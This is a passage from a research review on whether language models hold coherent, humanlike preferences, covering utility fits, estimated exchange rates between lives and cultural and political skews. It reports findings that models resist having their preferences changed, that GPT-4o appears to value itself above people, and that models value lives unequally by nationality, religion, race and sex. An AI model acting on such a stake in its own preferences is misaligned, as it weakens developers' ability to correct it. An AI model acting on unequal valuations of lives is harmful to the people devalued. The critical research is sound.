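| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Size didn't help much. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, and the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%. Reasoning helped all three GPT models but not GLM-4.5. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they put them in the right order 97.3% of the time on average, so they understood which outcomes were better. But when they compared those steps with other outcomes, their choices didn't respect that order.

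Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of coherence were overstated, but their results are closer to the original study's than they appear. A drop at any of six steps disqualifies a sequence, so if each step independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a drop, only about 60% of sequences would pass. However, a model can also pass by ignoring the differences between versions. If it rejects all seven versions of an outcome, its sequence is flat and passes. The sequences from Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, were notably flat.

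The inconsistency varied by topic. Without reasoning, the models did best on outcomes about life and species (68%) and worst on personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%). The researchers suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text, which would make the inconsistency itself humanlike, but the study did not examine any training text.

### One ranking or several

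Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) develop that idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In their view, a model's inconsistent choices may come from several consistent rankings, any of which can determine a given answer. Similarly, three voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

They first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of seven open models. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, most theories of noisy choice imply that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. The language models broke this rule more often than noise could explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should kill, it tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather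 than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

This objection to the Thurstonian fit is weaker than it seems, because the rule assumes equal noise for every outcome, while Mazeika's team estimated a separate σ for each. Suppose A has μ = 1 and σ = 3, B has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and C has μ = 0 and σ = 0.4. Then B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 63% of the time. A single ranking can therefore break the rule if the utility of some outcomes is very uncertain. But it can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

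Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)], summed over rankings k

Here πₖ is the share of choices governed by ranking k, αₖ is the chance of answering at random, θ is an item's score in that ranking, and σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The formula has the same structure as the earlier description of a base model as many possible speakers. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, though the single ranking used for comparison had equal noise.

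Not all of these rankings should be read as sets of values, because models' moral choices may contain the same kind of confusion they show about facts. Several models also needed more than one ranking to compare the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, when the city is actually 19th.

Rewording a question or changing its setting can also bring out different preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that sampling several phrasings of moral choices revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides. Mazeika and colleagues, however, had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed across seven languages, different option labels, or long logs of programming work placed before the question. But a programming log is unlikely to make a model answer as someone else. Instructions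 to answer as a particular politician did change the utilities, and the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries, and fit separate utilities for each context. The original fits probably describe the default assistant well, but not everything the same model can be led to prefer.

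### Why capable models agree

The study's most relevant finding for alignment by default is that, among 21 models from four companies, more capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it. If so, learning from human text would push every sufficiently capable model towards the same values.

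The experiment can't test this because it seems to have included no base models. The main experiment used 18 open models and five commercial ones. The appendix lists 33 models, described as the chat models used for most experiments, and every open model on that list is a version its developer had trained to chat or follow instructions.

Shared post-training could explain the convergence equally well. The companies all wanted helpful assistants that avoid offence. A model can also pick up stances from another company's assistant through training data, as when a Llama model trained on GPT-3.5's conversations picked up its neutrality. Post-training has also become more elaborate, so newer and more capable models may have had more of it.

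Part of the convergence may even come from the measurement. Noise in two sets of estimates lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Two models with identical underlying preferences would have an observed correlation of 0.4 if both reliabilities were 0.4, and 0.9 if both were 0.9. Small models answer less consistently, so their utilities would look less alike even if size made no difference to what they preferred. The researchers also concede that each model is free to assume its own starting point. A model that believes cancer has already been cured would see little value in the news of a cure.

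Evidence from base models partly supports the pretraining hypothesis. They can predict ordinary moral judgements well without post-training, so they probably share the broad outline of the ranking, with a fall in poverty near the top and an asteroid strike near the bottom. But the pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed over freedom and love, and the gap between their post-trained versions tended to be wider in larger models. Pretraining may well lead models to agree about what is good and bad but not about priorities.

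Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, the pretrained version of GLM-4.5. Only 10.1% of its sequences never went down, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. This gap is weaker evidence that post-training creates consistency than it looks, because they scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer but sampled answers from the post-trained one. When sampled answers are nearly always the same, they produce many flat stretches, which pass. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so even a tiny dip fails. On a separate test for an overall upward trend, the base model did slightly better, with a significant trend in 87.4% of its sequences against 79.1%. Pretraining may supply the ordering, while post-training makes the choices decisive. Scoring several pairs of base and post-trained models in the same way would be an easy way to test this.

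### What a consistent ranking can contain

High accuracy doesn't show whether the preferences are good. Suppose someone reversed every answer GPT-4o gave, so that it preferred the asteroid to the kayak and rising poverty to falling poverty. Every μ would change sign, every probability p would become 1 − p, and the fit would still predict 92.0% of held-out choices. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would score close to 100%.

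The measure can't show that preferences are humanlike either. The alphabetical program chooses consistently but not as a person would, and real people contradict themselves. Mazeika and colleagues didn't ask any people to choose among the 500 outcomes, so they had no human ranking to compare with the models'.

The work on runaway cars did include human choices, and these show that a consistent model can be humanlike in a narrow way. Chawla and colleagues found that 59% of human choices fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, while another 26% fitted one that protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ranking that resembled the first, so they were perfectly coherent by this measure but had no counterpart to the minority view.

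Researchers have to look at the utilities themselves to learn what a model prefers, and *Utility Engineering* found a mixture of reassuring and concerning preferences. More capable models placed less value on outcomes that gave them coercive power. They were also more averse to having their preferences reversed later, which is a concern because developers may need to correct them. Their choices between money now and money later came closer to hyperbolic discounting, the pattern typical of people, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The result that drew the most attention, unequal exchange rates between human lives, came from the same kind of fit. Consistency makes such preferences easier to predict, but it would also make bad ones more dangerous in a system that acted on them.

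### Rewriting the preferences

Mazeika and colleagues proposed changing a model's utilities directly, and tried this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly is a representative group of people who meet to discuss a question. In the simulation, a larger Llama model played every citizen. For each question, it received six profiles based on American census records, with details such as age, occupation and income, plus a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes.

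If a share p of the citizens preferred the first outcome, the training tried to make this quantity small:

−p · log P(first) − (1 − p) · log P(second)

The first term of the training loss is smallest when the model picks the first outcome with probability p, so the model learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before this training, to preserve its other abilities.

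After two passes through 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2%. Its preferences on American policy also moved away from the political cluster that includes most assistants.

The test was fairly easy. All the questions used the same 373 outcomes, so each one had appeared about 110 times over the two training passes, and the test questions only paired them differently. The results also don't show that the model came to share Americans' values, because no Americans took part. The initial 73.2% is agreement between two Llama models, one of which was playing a series of characters.

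Even so, about 10,000 questions is a tiny amount of training compared with what companies use to make an assistant. If so little training can change this many choices, the ranking that researchers find in a finished assistant may come as much from the last stage of training as from human text. The study didn't test how fully the training replaced the original ranking. Partisan Llama models kept traces of an earlier preference that 40 examples could revive, and the original ranking may also survive beneath the assembly's.

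## Unequal exchange rates between human lives

The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this ratio from forced choices, not from anything GPT-4o wrote about it, using the same Thurstonian fit as in their tests of consistency. They note that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

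Few people would accept such a ranking in a powerful system, so if the result is sound, it counts against alignment by default. It would also mean that OpenAI's post-training either failed to remove the ranking or created it. But getting from the model's answers to the figure of ten to one takes a fairly long calculation.

### From a preference to an exchange rate

Each outcome in the experiment is some number N of people from one group surviving a terminal illness. The researchers estimate a utility for every combination of group and number, then fit a curve to each group's utilities:

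U(N) = a ln N + b

The slope a measures how much the number of people matters. The intercept b is the utility of saving one person from that group. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

An exchange rate comes from setting two utilities equal. For Japanese lives (J) and American lives (A),

a_J ln N_J + b_J = a_A ln N_A + b_A

and solving for the number of Americans gives

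N_A = exp[(a_J ln N_J + b_J − b_A) / a_A]

If the two slopes are the same, this simplifies to

N_A / N_J = exp(Δb / a), where Δb = b_J − b_A

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives compared. For example, if Δb is 1.15 and the slopes are 1 for Japan and 0.8 for the United States, one Japanese life equals about 4 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 1,330. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one number for each pair of groups.

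The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope. If every utility has a variance of 1 and the model saves one Japanese person rather than one American 79% of the time, then Φ(Δb/√2) = 0.79, so Δb is about 1.15. A slope of 1 then gives an exchange rate of exp(1.15), or about 3 to 1, while a slope of 0.5 gives exp(2.3), or about 10 to 1.

The model favours Japan equally in both cases, but the number of lives affects its choices less in the second. With a slope of 0.5, it would save ten people rather than one from the same country only 79% of the time, compared with 95% for a slope of 1. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from strong favouritism, or from mild favouritism in a model whose choices depend only weakly on how many people live. As the slope approaches zero, even a tiny preference for one country produces an enormous rate.

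At the exchange rate, the model is indifferent between the two options. Mazeika's team believes GPT-4o expresses indifference by answering "A" whichever option is listed first. If they are right, GPT-4o would often choose between ten Americans and one Japanese person by picking whichever came first. More troublingly, it should lean towards one Japanese person over five Americans.

Even then, the curve has two readings. Since exp(U/a) = N × exp(b/a), the model would make the same choices if it counted each American as a tenth of a Japanese person. It would also do so if the word "Japan" added a fixed bonus to an option, regardless of the number of people, and each extra life added the same utility in both countries. The first reading sounds like a judgement about what people are worth, and the second more like a reaction to a word. Changing a group's name without changing its members would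 help to distinguish them.

### What GPT-4o's choices implied

The eleven countries, from most to least valued, were Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. For religion, the order was Muslim, atheist, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Christian, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life in value.

In a third experiment, Mazeika and colleagues measured how GPT-4o valued quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year of full health) for different individuals. Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education, came first. GPT-4o itself came second, just ahead of "a middle-class American". Another AI agent ranked below Paris Hilton but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin, with Putin last.

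The order of the individuals is more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps between them. The graph of their fitted curves covers amounts from about a tenth of a year to ten years, a hundredfold range, but the exchange rates appear on an axis from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond about a hundred to one requires extending the curves past the amounts in the graph. The researchers also left out anyone whose utilities fitted the logarithmic curve badly.

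The estimates underlying the curves are also noisy. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist re-ran some of the experiments with the released code and found that the fit sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, replied that asking about every possible pair usually puts the sums of money in the right order, and that sampling only some pairs gives a good approximation. He also reported nearly identical exchange rates across repeated runs. This suggests that chance variation is small, but errors can still matter because the rate is exponential in Δb. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.3 in Δb multiplies the rate by 1.8.

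### Whether GPT-4o values itself above people

Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish for valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but the outcome they tested referred only to "You". Their graph labels it "GPT-4o (self-valuation)", though the model may not have taken "You" to mean itself. If the claim were right, this would be the most worrying of the results, since a system that puts itself ahead of people has a motive to resist them.

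In human writing, "you" nearly always means a person, and extra years of healthy life are good for a person. It is much less clear what they would be for a language model. In a smaller test by nostalgebraist, GPT-4o-mini valued life years for "you" far more than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". It valued life years for an AI assistant described without the word "you" far less than either.

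Much of the apparent selfishness therefore seems to come from the model answering as if it were human. Claude made a similar mistake when it told Anthropic's staff that it would deliver snacks in person. The test used a smaller model than the original, and the gap between the second and third wordings means the model may still have some preference for itself. Still, we would expect pretraining on human text to produce a habit of answering as a person, which is a different problem from an AI knowingly putting its own interests first.

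### Stating who dies

In the original questions, the model had to choose between, for example, 600 Christians being cured and 500 Muslims being cured, without being told what would happen to the other group. In nostalgebraist's version, each option also stated that the other group would die. If the original questions measured how the model trades one group's lives against another's, adding this information should have made little difference.

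| GPT-4o's valuation | Original wording | With deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| One Nigerian life, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| One American life, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| One Muslim life, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One Christian life, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, 6.2 American lives equaled one Japanese life, somewhat fewer than the published ten. When the wording stated the deaths, the number fell to 1.7. The number of Christian lives equal to one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and nostalgebraist was not sure that the experiment could distinguish 1.4 from 1.

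The order of these groups stayed the same, so the new wording did not remove the pattern. It may not even have changed how much the model favoured each group. Mentioning deaths could make the model more sensitive to numbers, which would raise the slope and lower the rate. If Δb stayed the same, the slope would have to be about 3.6 times steeper to account for the change in the rate between Japan and the United States. Either way, the ten-to-one figure describes answers to a particular question, and we should not expect it to carry over to a real decision.

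Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities hardly changed when they reworded the question, but this is compatible with nostalgebraist's result. Their rewordings, such as asking which option the model would select, kept the same meaning, and none stated who would die. They also measured stability by correlating whole sets of utilities. These sets covered outcomes ranging from an asteroid strike to a cure for a child, so the gap between two groups of patients could shrink a lot without changing the correlation much.

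### The value of a life and the value of news

According to nostalgebraist, the models often misread the question. In one test, GPT-4o-mini had a 68% chance of choosing to receive $30 over a Muslim person being cured. When asked to explain such an answer, it wrote that the money would benefit it directly, while the cure lacked context about the wider world. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the person would die if the model took the money. The model seemed instead to be choosing which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. That would make the choice less shocking, because people recover from serious illnesses every day but strangers rarely hand out $30.

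This answer was not robust. When nostalgebraist reversed the order, the model was almost certain to choose the cure. Mazeika tried the same question and got the cure more than 95% of the time. He added that sums of money ranked near the bottom of the fitted rankings, so the published results don't imply that the model would let someone die for $30.

However, Mazeika agreed with the broader point about news. The researchers had deliberately asked the model to compare "observations about the state of the world" against what it considered normal, and hadn't designed the two options to be mutually exclusive. He conceded that the paper should have been clearer about this, and said that stating the deaths describes different worlds, so the utilities shouldn't be exactly the same.

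The reply was that this undermines the paper's own description of its findings. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is plainly good, but the same news about an American is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare in the United States and the case may be a sign of an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the news about the Nigerian while valuing the two lives equally. If the experiment measures preferences between pieces of news, it is misleading to describe the result as the value of American lives or as a moral bias.

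Mazeika replied that terminal illness exists everywhere, so a recovery in one country shouldn't reveal anything surprising about that country. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the question made it fairly clear that the options were mutually exclusive, and had little effect on the rates. But nostalgebraist pointed out that, based on the released code, the published graph seemed to come from a version without those words, and that Mazeika had earlier said the options were not meant to be exclusive. The discussion ended with the disagreement unresolved.

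The news explanation is right about how the paper should be read, but it can't fully explain the results. It might explain some of the differences between countries. It doesn't explain why a Christian's recovery should be worse news than an atheist's, since terminal illness is no more surprising in one than in the other. It also doesn't explain the smaller differences that remained when the options stated who would die.

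### Neutral answers and time to reason

Another weakness of forced choices is that they don't let a model answer that the lives are equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that GPT-4o valued the lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. They also found that models' apparent preferences on questions about cultural values shifted with the questions' wording and order.

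A forced choice may detect a real leaning that a neutral option hides. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may say "either" when allowed to, but still choose tea eight times out of ten when made to pick one. Post-training also makes a model more likely to choose the neutral answer, because developers reward assistants for treating people as equals.

The neutral option does show that the leaning is weak compared with the model's tendency to treat people equally. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of ten to one, because someone who thought a Japanese life was worth ten American lives wouldn't call one of each equal. Unequal numbers test equality more strictly. A model that values all lives equally should save ten people rather than one whatever their nationality, even with a neutral answer available. If it answers "equal" to that question too, it is avoiding the choice.

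Mazeika said that reasoning has a similar effect. Letting models write out their reasoning before answering "brings the exchange rates much closer to 1", he said, comparing this to how people's quick intuitions differ from their slower deliberation. He said the paper would soon include these results, but the version published at NeurIPS doesn't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

People disagree about whether answers given with or without reasoning matter more. One commenter argued that any future system deciding who lives or dies would almost certainly reason first, so the exchange rates found without reasoning reveal little about the systems people should worry about. Another replied that such decisions are most likely in war and medicine, where urgency could favour models that answer immediately. The first argument seems stronger for deliberate decisions about lives, given how cheap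 reasoning has become. But a leaning could also affect small decisions that nobody asks a model to reason about, such as which of two patients' messages to summarise first.

### Results for newer models

In 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and added comparisons by race, sex and immigration status. The results are worth reporting because they cover several companies' models, but they have not been peer reviewed, and the method probably has the same problem with wording as the original.

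| Model | Value of a white life |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1/8 of a Black life, 1/18 of a South Asian life |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1/12 of a Black life, 1/17 of a South Asian life |
| GPT-5 | About 1/20 of the life of anyone else |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 | Much the same as GPT-5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About the same as other lives |

Most of the models also favoured women over men, though usually by less. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one woman as much as about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Arctotherium found only Grok 4 Fast to be roughly egalitarian about both race and sex, and suspected that its developer, xAI, had done this deliberately. Arctotherium's main reason was that the results resembled the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk. The resemblance is suggestive but doesn't show how xAI trained the model.

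The results for immigration are the most informative, because two of the categories, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", contain roughly the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than any other category and illegal aliens less than any except ICE agents, the officers who enforce American immigration law. GPT-5 valued illegal aliens about three times as much as ICE agents, and legal immigrants about 33 times as much as ICE agents. It valued all immigrants other than illegal aliens roughly equally, so it valued people about eleven times as much when they were called undocumented immigrants instead of illegal aliens.

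That is slightly more than the original gap between Japanese and American lives. A model that valued the people themselves could not give such different answers about them, so the second reading of the curve looks much better than the first, at least for these categories. On that reading, the model attaches a bonus or a penalty to a phrase, and the calculation converts it into a number of lives.

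All of these models now have successors. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that deployment context affects how a model ranks countries, so a ranking from a question asked without such context may not hold when the same model is deployed as, for example, a medical assistant.

### Whether the pattern is humanlike

Valuing lives unequally is humanlike. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, millions of people from around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They tended to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, people of high status over people of low status. Chawla and colleagues found that people also disagree about such choices.

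These experiments don't show that GPT-4o's particular ranking is humanlike. The Moral Machine varied characteristics such as age, sex and status, but not nationality or religion, so it provides no human exchange rate between Japanese and American lives for comparison. We would have to ask people the same questions to learn whether ten to one, or 1.7 to one, is within the human range. Their answers would probably depend on the wording too.

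People usually favour their own group, including their family, their country and those who share their religion. An American company made GPT-4o, and Americans wrote a large share of the English text on the web. If the model had absorbed its writers' loyalties, Americans and Christians should have come near the top, but they came last. The ranking may still have come from human text, but not by copying people's usual preference for their own group.

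Perceived need fits the country ranking much better. The model orders the countries almost exactly by average income, from poorest to richest. A person who gives to overseas charities might make similar choices, reasoning that a Nigerian with a terminal illness has fewer other people to turn to. That motive would be humanlike and fairly benign, even if few donors would say that an American's life is worth less. The model may be applying a rule about where help is most needed to a question that assumes the help has already worked. However, need doesn't explain why Christians, many of whom live in poor countries, ranked last among the religions.

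Attitudes in the training text could explain more of the pattern, particularly the effect of names. Writers who use the phrase "illegal aliens" usually disapprove of the people they describe, while those who use "undocumented immigrants" are usually more sympathetic. A model has to learn this difference to predict text well. If it then judges an option partly by the attitudes that usually accompany its wording, its choices will change with the name even when the people are the same. The ranking of individuals also seems to fit this explanation, with a widely admired campaigner at the top and Putin at the bottom.

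Post-training could have produced or strengthened these leanings. Companies train assistants to avoid demeaning groups that have suffered discrimination, and an assistant that learned this too broadly might favour those groups even when choosing who lives. This fits the low value that several companies' models assign to white lives. Grok 4 Fast makes this explanation more plausible, since it didn't show the pattern even though its developers presumably also trained it on a lot of web text. DeepSeek's similarity to GPT-5 is less helpful, because a Chinese company could have got an American pattern from either English web text or training on American assistants' answers.

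The corpus and post-training explanations seem to account for the most, and both could be true. Human text would supply the associations between groups and approval, while post-training would determine which of them the assistant acts on when it can't call two options equal. The exchange rates would then draw on humanlike associations, but the resulting ranking might not be one that any large group of people holds.

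Developers could separate the two explanations by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it. They would need to score the probabilities of whole answers, because the base model tends to pick the first option. Their questions would need to state who dies, include unequal numbers, and describe some groups by more than one name. If the base model already had the same order, pretraining would be the likely source. If the order appeared only in the assistant, the unequal rates would reflect how companies train assistants more than what models learn from human text.

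## Whose values models resemble: cultural and political skews

GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality and religion may not match the view of any large group of people. On more ordinary questions, such as how important God is or whether the state should spend more on welfare, researchers can compare models' answers with people's survey answers. Most models' answers are closer to those of people in rich Western countries than to those of people elsewhere, and closer to the political left than to the right. Alignment by default would give models human values, so it matters which people a model resembles and whether pretraining is the reason.

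### Human text as a sample of humanity

People who write a lot online differ from the general population. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users more faithfully than those of people offline, and did better for countries where most people are online and for groups with more education and income. The people who assemble training data also come from a narrow range of places. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, the vast majority of which came from Europe and North America. African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%.

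Unequal amounts of writing can reverse a majority. If group g writes a share w_g of all text, and a share v_g of its writing supports some policy, then the share of all text supporting the policy is

v(text) = Σ w_g · v_g

A fair survey would weight each group by its share of the population, but training text weights each group by how much it writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people live in villages and 30% in cities, and that 20% of villagers and 80% of city dwellers support a policy. Overall support is 38%. If villagers write only 30% of the text, 62% of the text supports the policy. The output of a model that reproduced this text perfectly would mostly support the policy, which most people oppose.

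The text must also be available to developers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishers of high-quality writing are making it harder to access, while governments have long distributed their messages for free. Developers then filter what they collect, and their judgments about which pages are good enough partly determine whose writing a model learns from. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 90% of the pretraining computation on a broad collection of web pages and the other 10% on a smaller, more heavily filtered one.

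### Placing a model on a map of cultures

Researchers usually measure cultural values with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality over several decades. Political scientists summarise the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which gives each country two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and the family. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

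Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used ten questions to place twelve models on a map of 88 countries. The questions cover matters such as national pride, trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. The researchers standardised the countries' average answers and found the weighted combination of answers on which countries differ most (PC₁), then the next most informative combination (PC₂). They rescaled these to match the published map:

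x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 (self-expression)

y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01 (secular-rational values)

A model's answers go through the same calculation, and the distance between two points is

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

GPT-4o is at (3.66, 0.18), about 0.45 from the average GPT position of (3.35, 0.50) found in an earlier study. Yi-6B, a Chinese model at (3.28, 0.53), is only 0.52 from GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini, made by the same company as GPT-4o, is 3.05 away at (6.05, −1.72). If these positions are reliable, the country where a model was built is a poor predictor of its position on the map.

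*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that five GPT models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on psychological tests. The models most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The less a population resembled these societies, the less the models resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70.

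Nguyen and Ahmad confirmed the general pattern. Two of their twelve models refused too many questions to have a position, and under neutral instructions the other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map. The individual positions were much less stable. Asking Mistral-7B to answer in a different tone moved it by up to 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Khan and colleagues had already found that models' apparent cultural preferences shift with wording. To measure the problem, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

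NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the variation in a model's answers when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is the variation when they reword it, and σ_culture is the variation between the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, including six of the ten for GPT-4o.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that models as a group lean Western, because σ_culture measures only how models differ from each other. If every model gave almost the same Western answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio enormous, even if that answer differed clearly from those of most of the world.

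The instructions also told each model that it was a human being, in most versions an average or typical one. The answers therefore show how a model portrays a typical person, which may differ from how the assistant would answer as itself.

### What models know about other cultures

A model might lean towards Western answers because it lacks information about other cultures, or because it defaults to a Western population unless the prompt names another. Recent models make these explanations easier to test. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four newer models to estimate what share of a population would give each answer to the survey questions. The prompt named either one of 40 countries or just "a population of adults". They repeated each question ten times and measured how far the estimates were from the country's most recent survey result. On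 their map, which uses a different scale from Nguyen and Ahmad's, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

| Model | Average error, no country named | Average error, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Always guessing the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40. All four models did worse when the prompt named no country, so their answers for "a population of adults" were well away from the middle of the range. Naming the country removed roughly 60–70% of the error. The models can therefore reproduce much of how other societies answer, and much of the skew comes from which people they represent by default. This fits the simulator view, on which a model falls back on the most likely speakers when the prompt doesn't say who is speaking.

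Some of this knowledge may come from text about the survey, whose results are public, rather than from what people in each country wrote. The knowledge was also uneven, with an average error of 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five countries that the models placed worst were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models also exaggerated self-expression values when they knew the country. Qwen, a Chinese model, exaggerated them most. It also made countries look more secular than they are, while the other three models made them look slightly more traditional.

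The models' picture of each country was also somewhat out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the survey round that best matched a model's answers was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only 45–68% of the movement. Daryani and colleagues also looked at six countries whose values had reversed direction, such as Indonesia and Japan, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Text about a society accumulates over decades, so a model that learns from all of it could easily underestimate recent change, although the study did not examine training data.

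### Whether the language of the prompt helps

Prompting a model in another language changes its answers, sometimes in the same way it changes people's. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged a friend's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when prompted in English than in Chinese. Earlier research had found the same difference in people.

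But changing the language does not reliably bring a model closer to the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with national surveys. The model's answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched WEIRD countries best. Daryani and colleagues reviewed other work and also concluded that changing the language does not consistently reduce the Western skew. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warn more generally that a model can communicate in a language without representing the culture well.

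One likely reason is that the language of a prompt is weak evidence of where the user is from. A Spanish prompt could come from Mexico City, Madrid or Miami. Naming the country is more informative, and when Tao and colleagues did so, the later GPT models' answers moved closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries. This helps users who know about the problem, but most people don't mention their nationality when they ask for advice.

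Researchers also disagree about how much the developer's home country matters. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models prioritized autonomy and Chinese models prioritized harmony. *Faithful or evasive?* cites an evaluation in which Chinese and American models did not divide neatly by country, and post-training method better explained which models resembled each other. Both findings could be right, since companies in the same country may use similar methods.

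### Political leanings before and after post-training

Two early studies of political views compared base models with post-trained ones, which most of the cultural studies did not do. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion polls, and compared models' answers with those of many demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The answers of models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback were closest to those of liberals, well-educated people and well-off people. In 2024, David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and to a set of base models. Most of the conversational models scored left of centre, while the base models scored near the centre.

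These results suggest that post-training moves models to the left, but the evidence about base models is weak. A test-taker who chooses at random will usually score near the centre of a political test, as will a model that divides its probability evenly among the options. Rozado considered his base-model results inconclusive because the models' answers were so incoherent. Liu and colleagues found that base models nearly always pick the first option, which is another reason to doubt their scores. The apparent move to the left could partly reflect post-training giving models a measurable position where they had none before.

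Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to study politics in *Utility Engineering*. They fitted utilities for 150 policy proposals for the United States, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama-3.3-70B play more than 30 political figures and typical party members, and fitted utilities to those answers too. Each model or politician then had a list of 150 numbers. To reduce a list to one score, the researchers used principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map:

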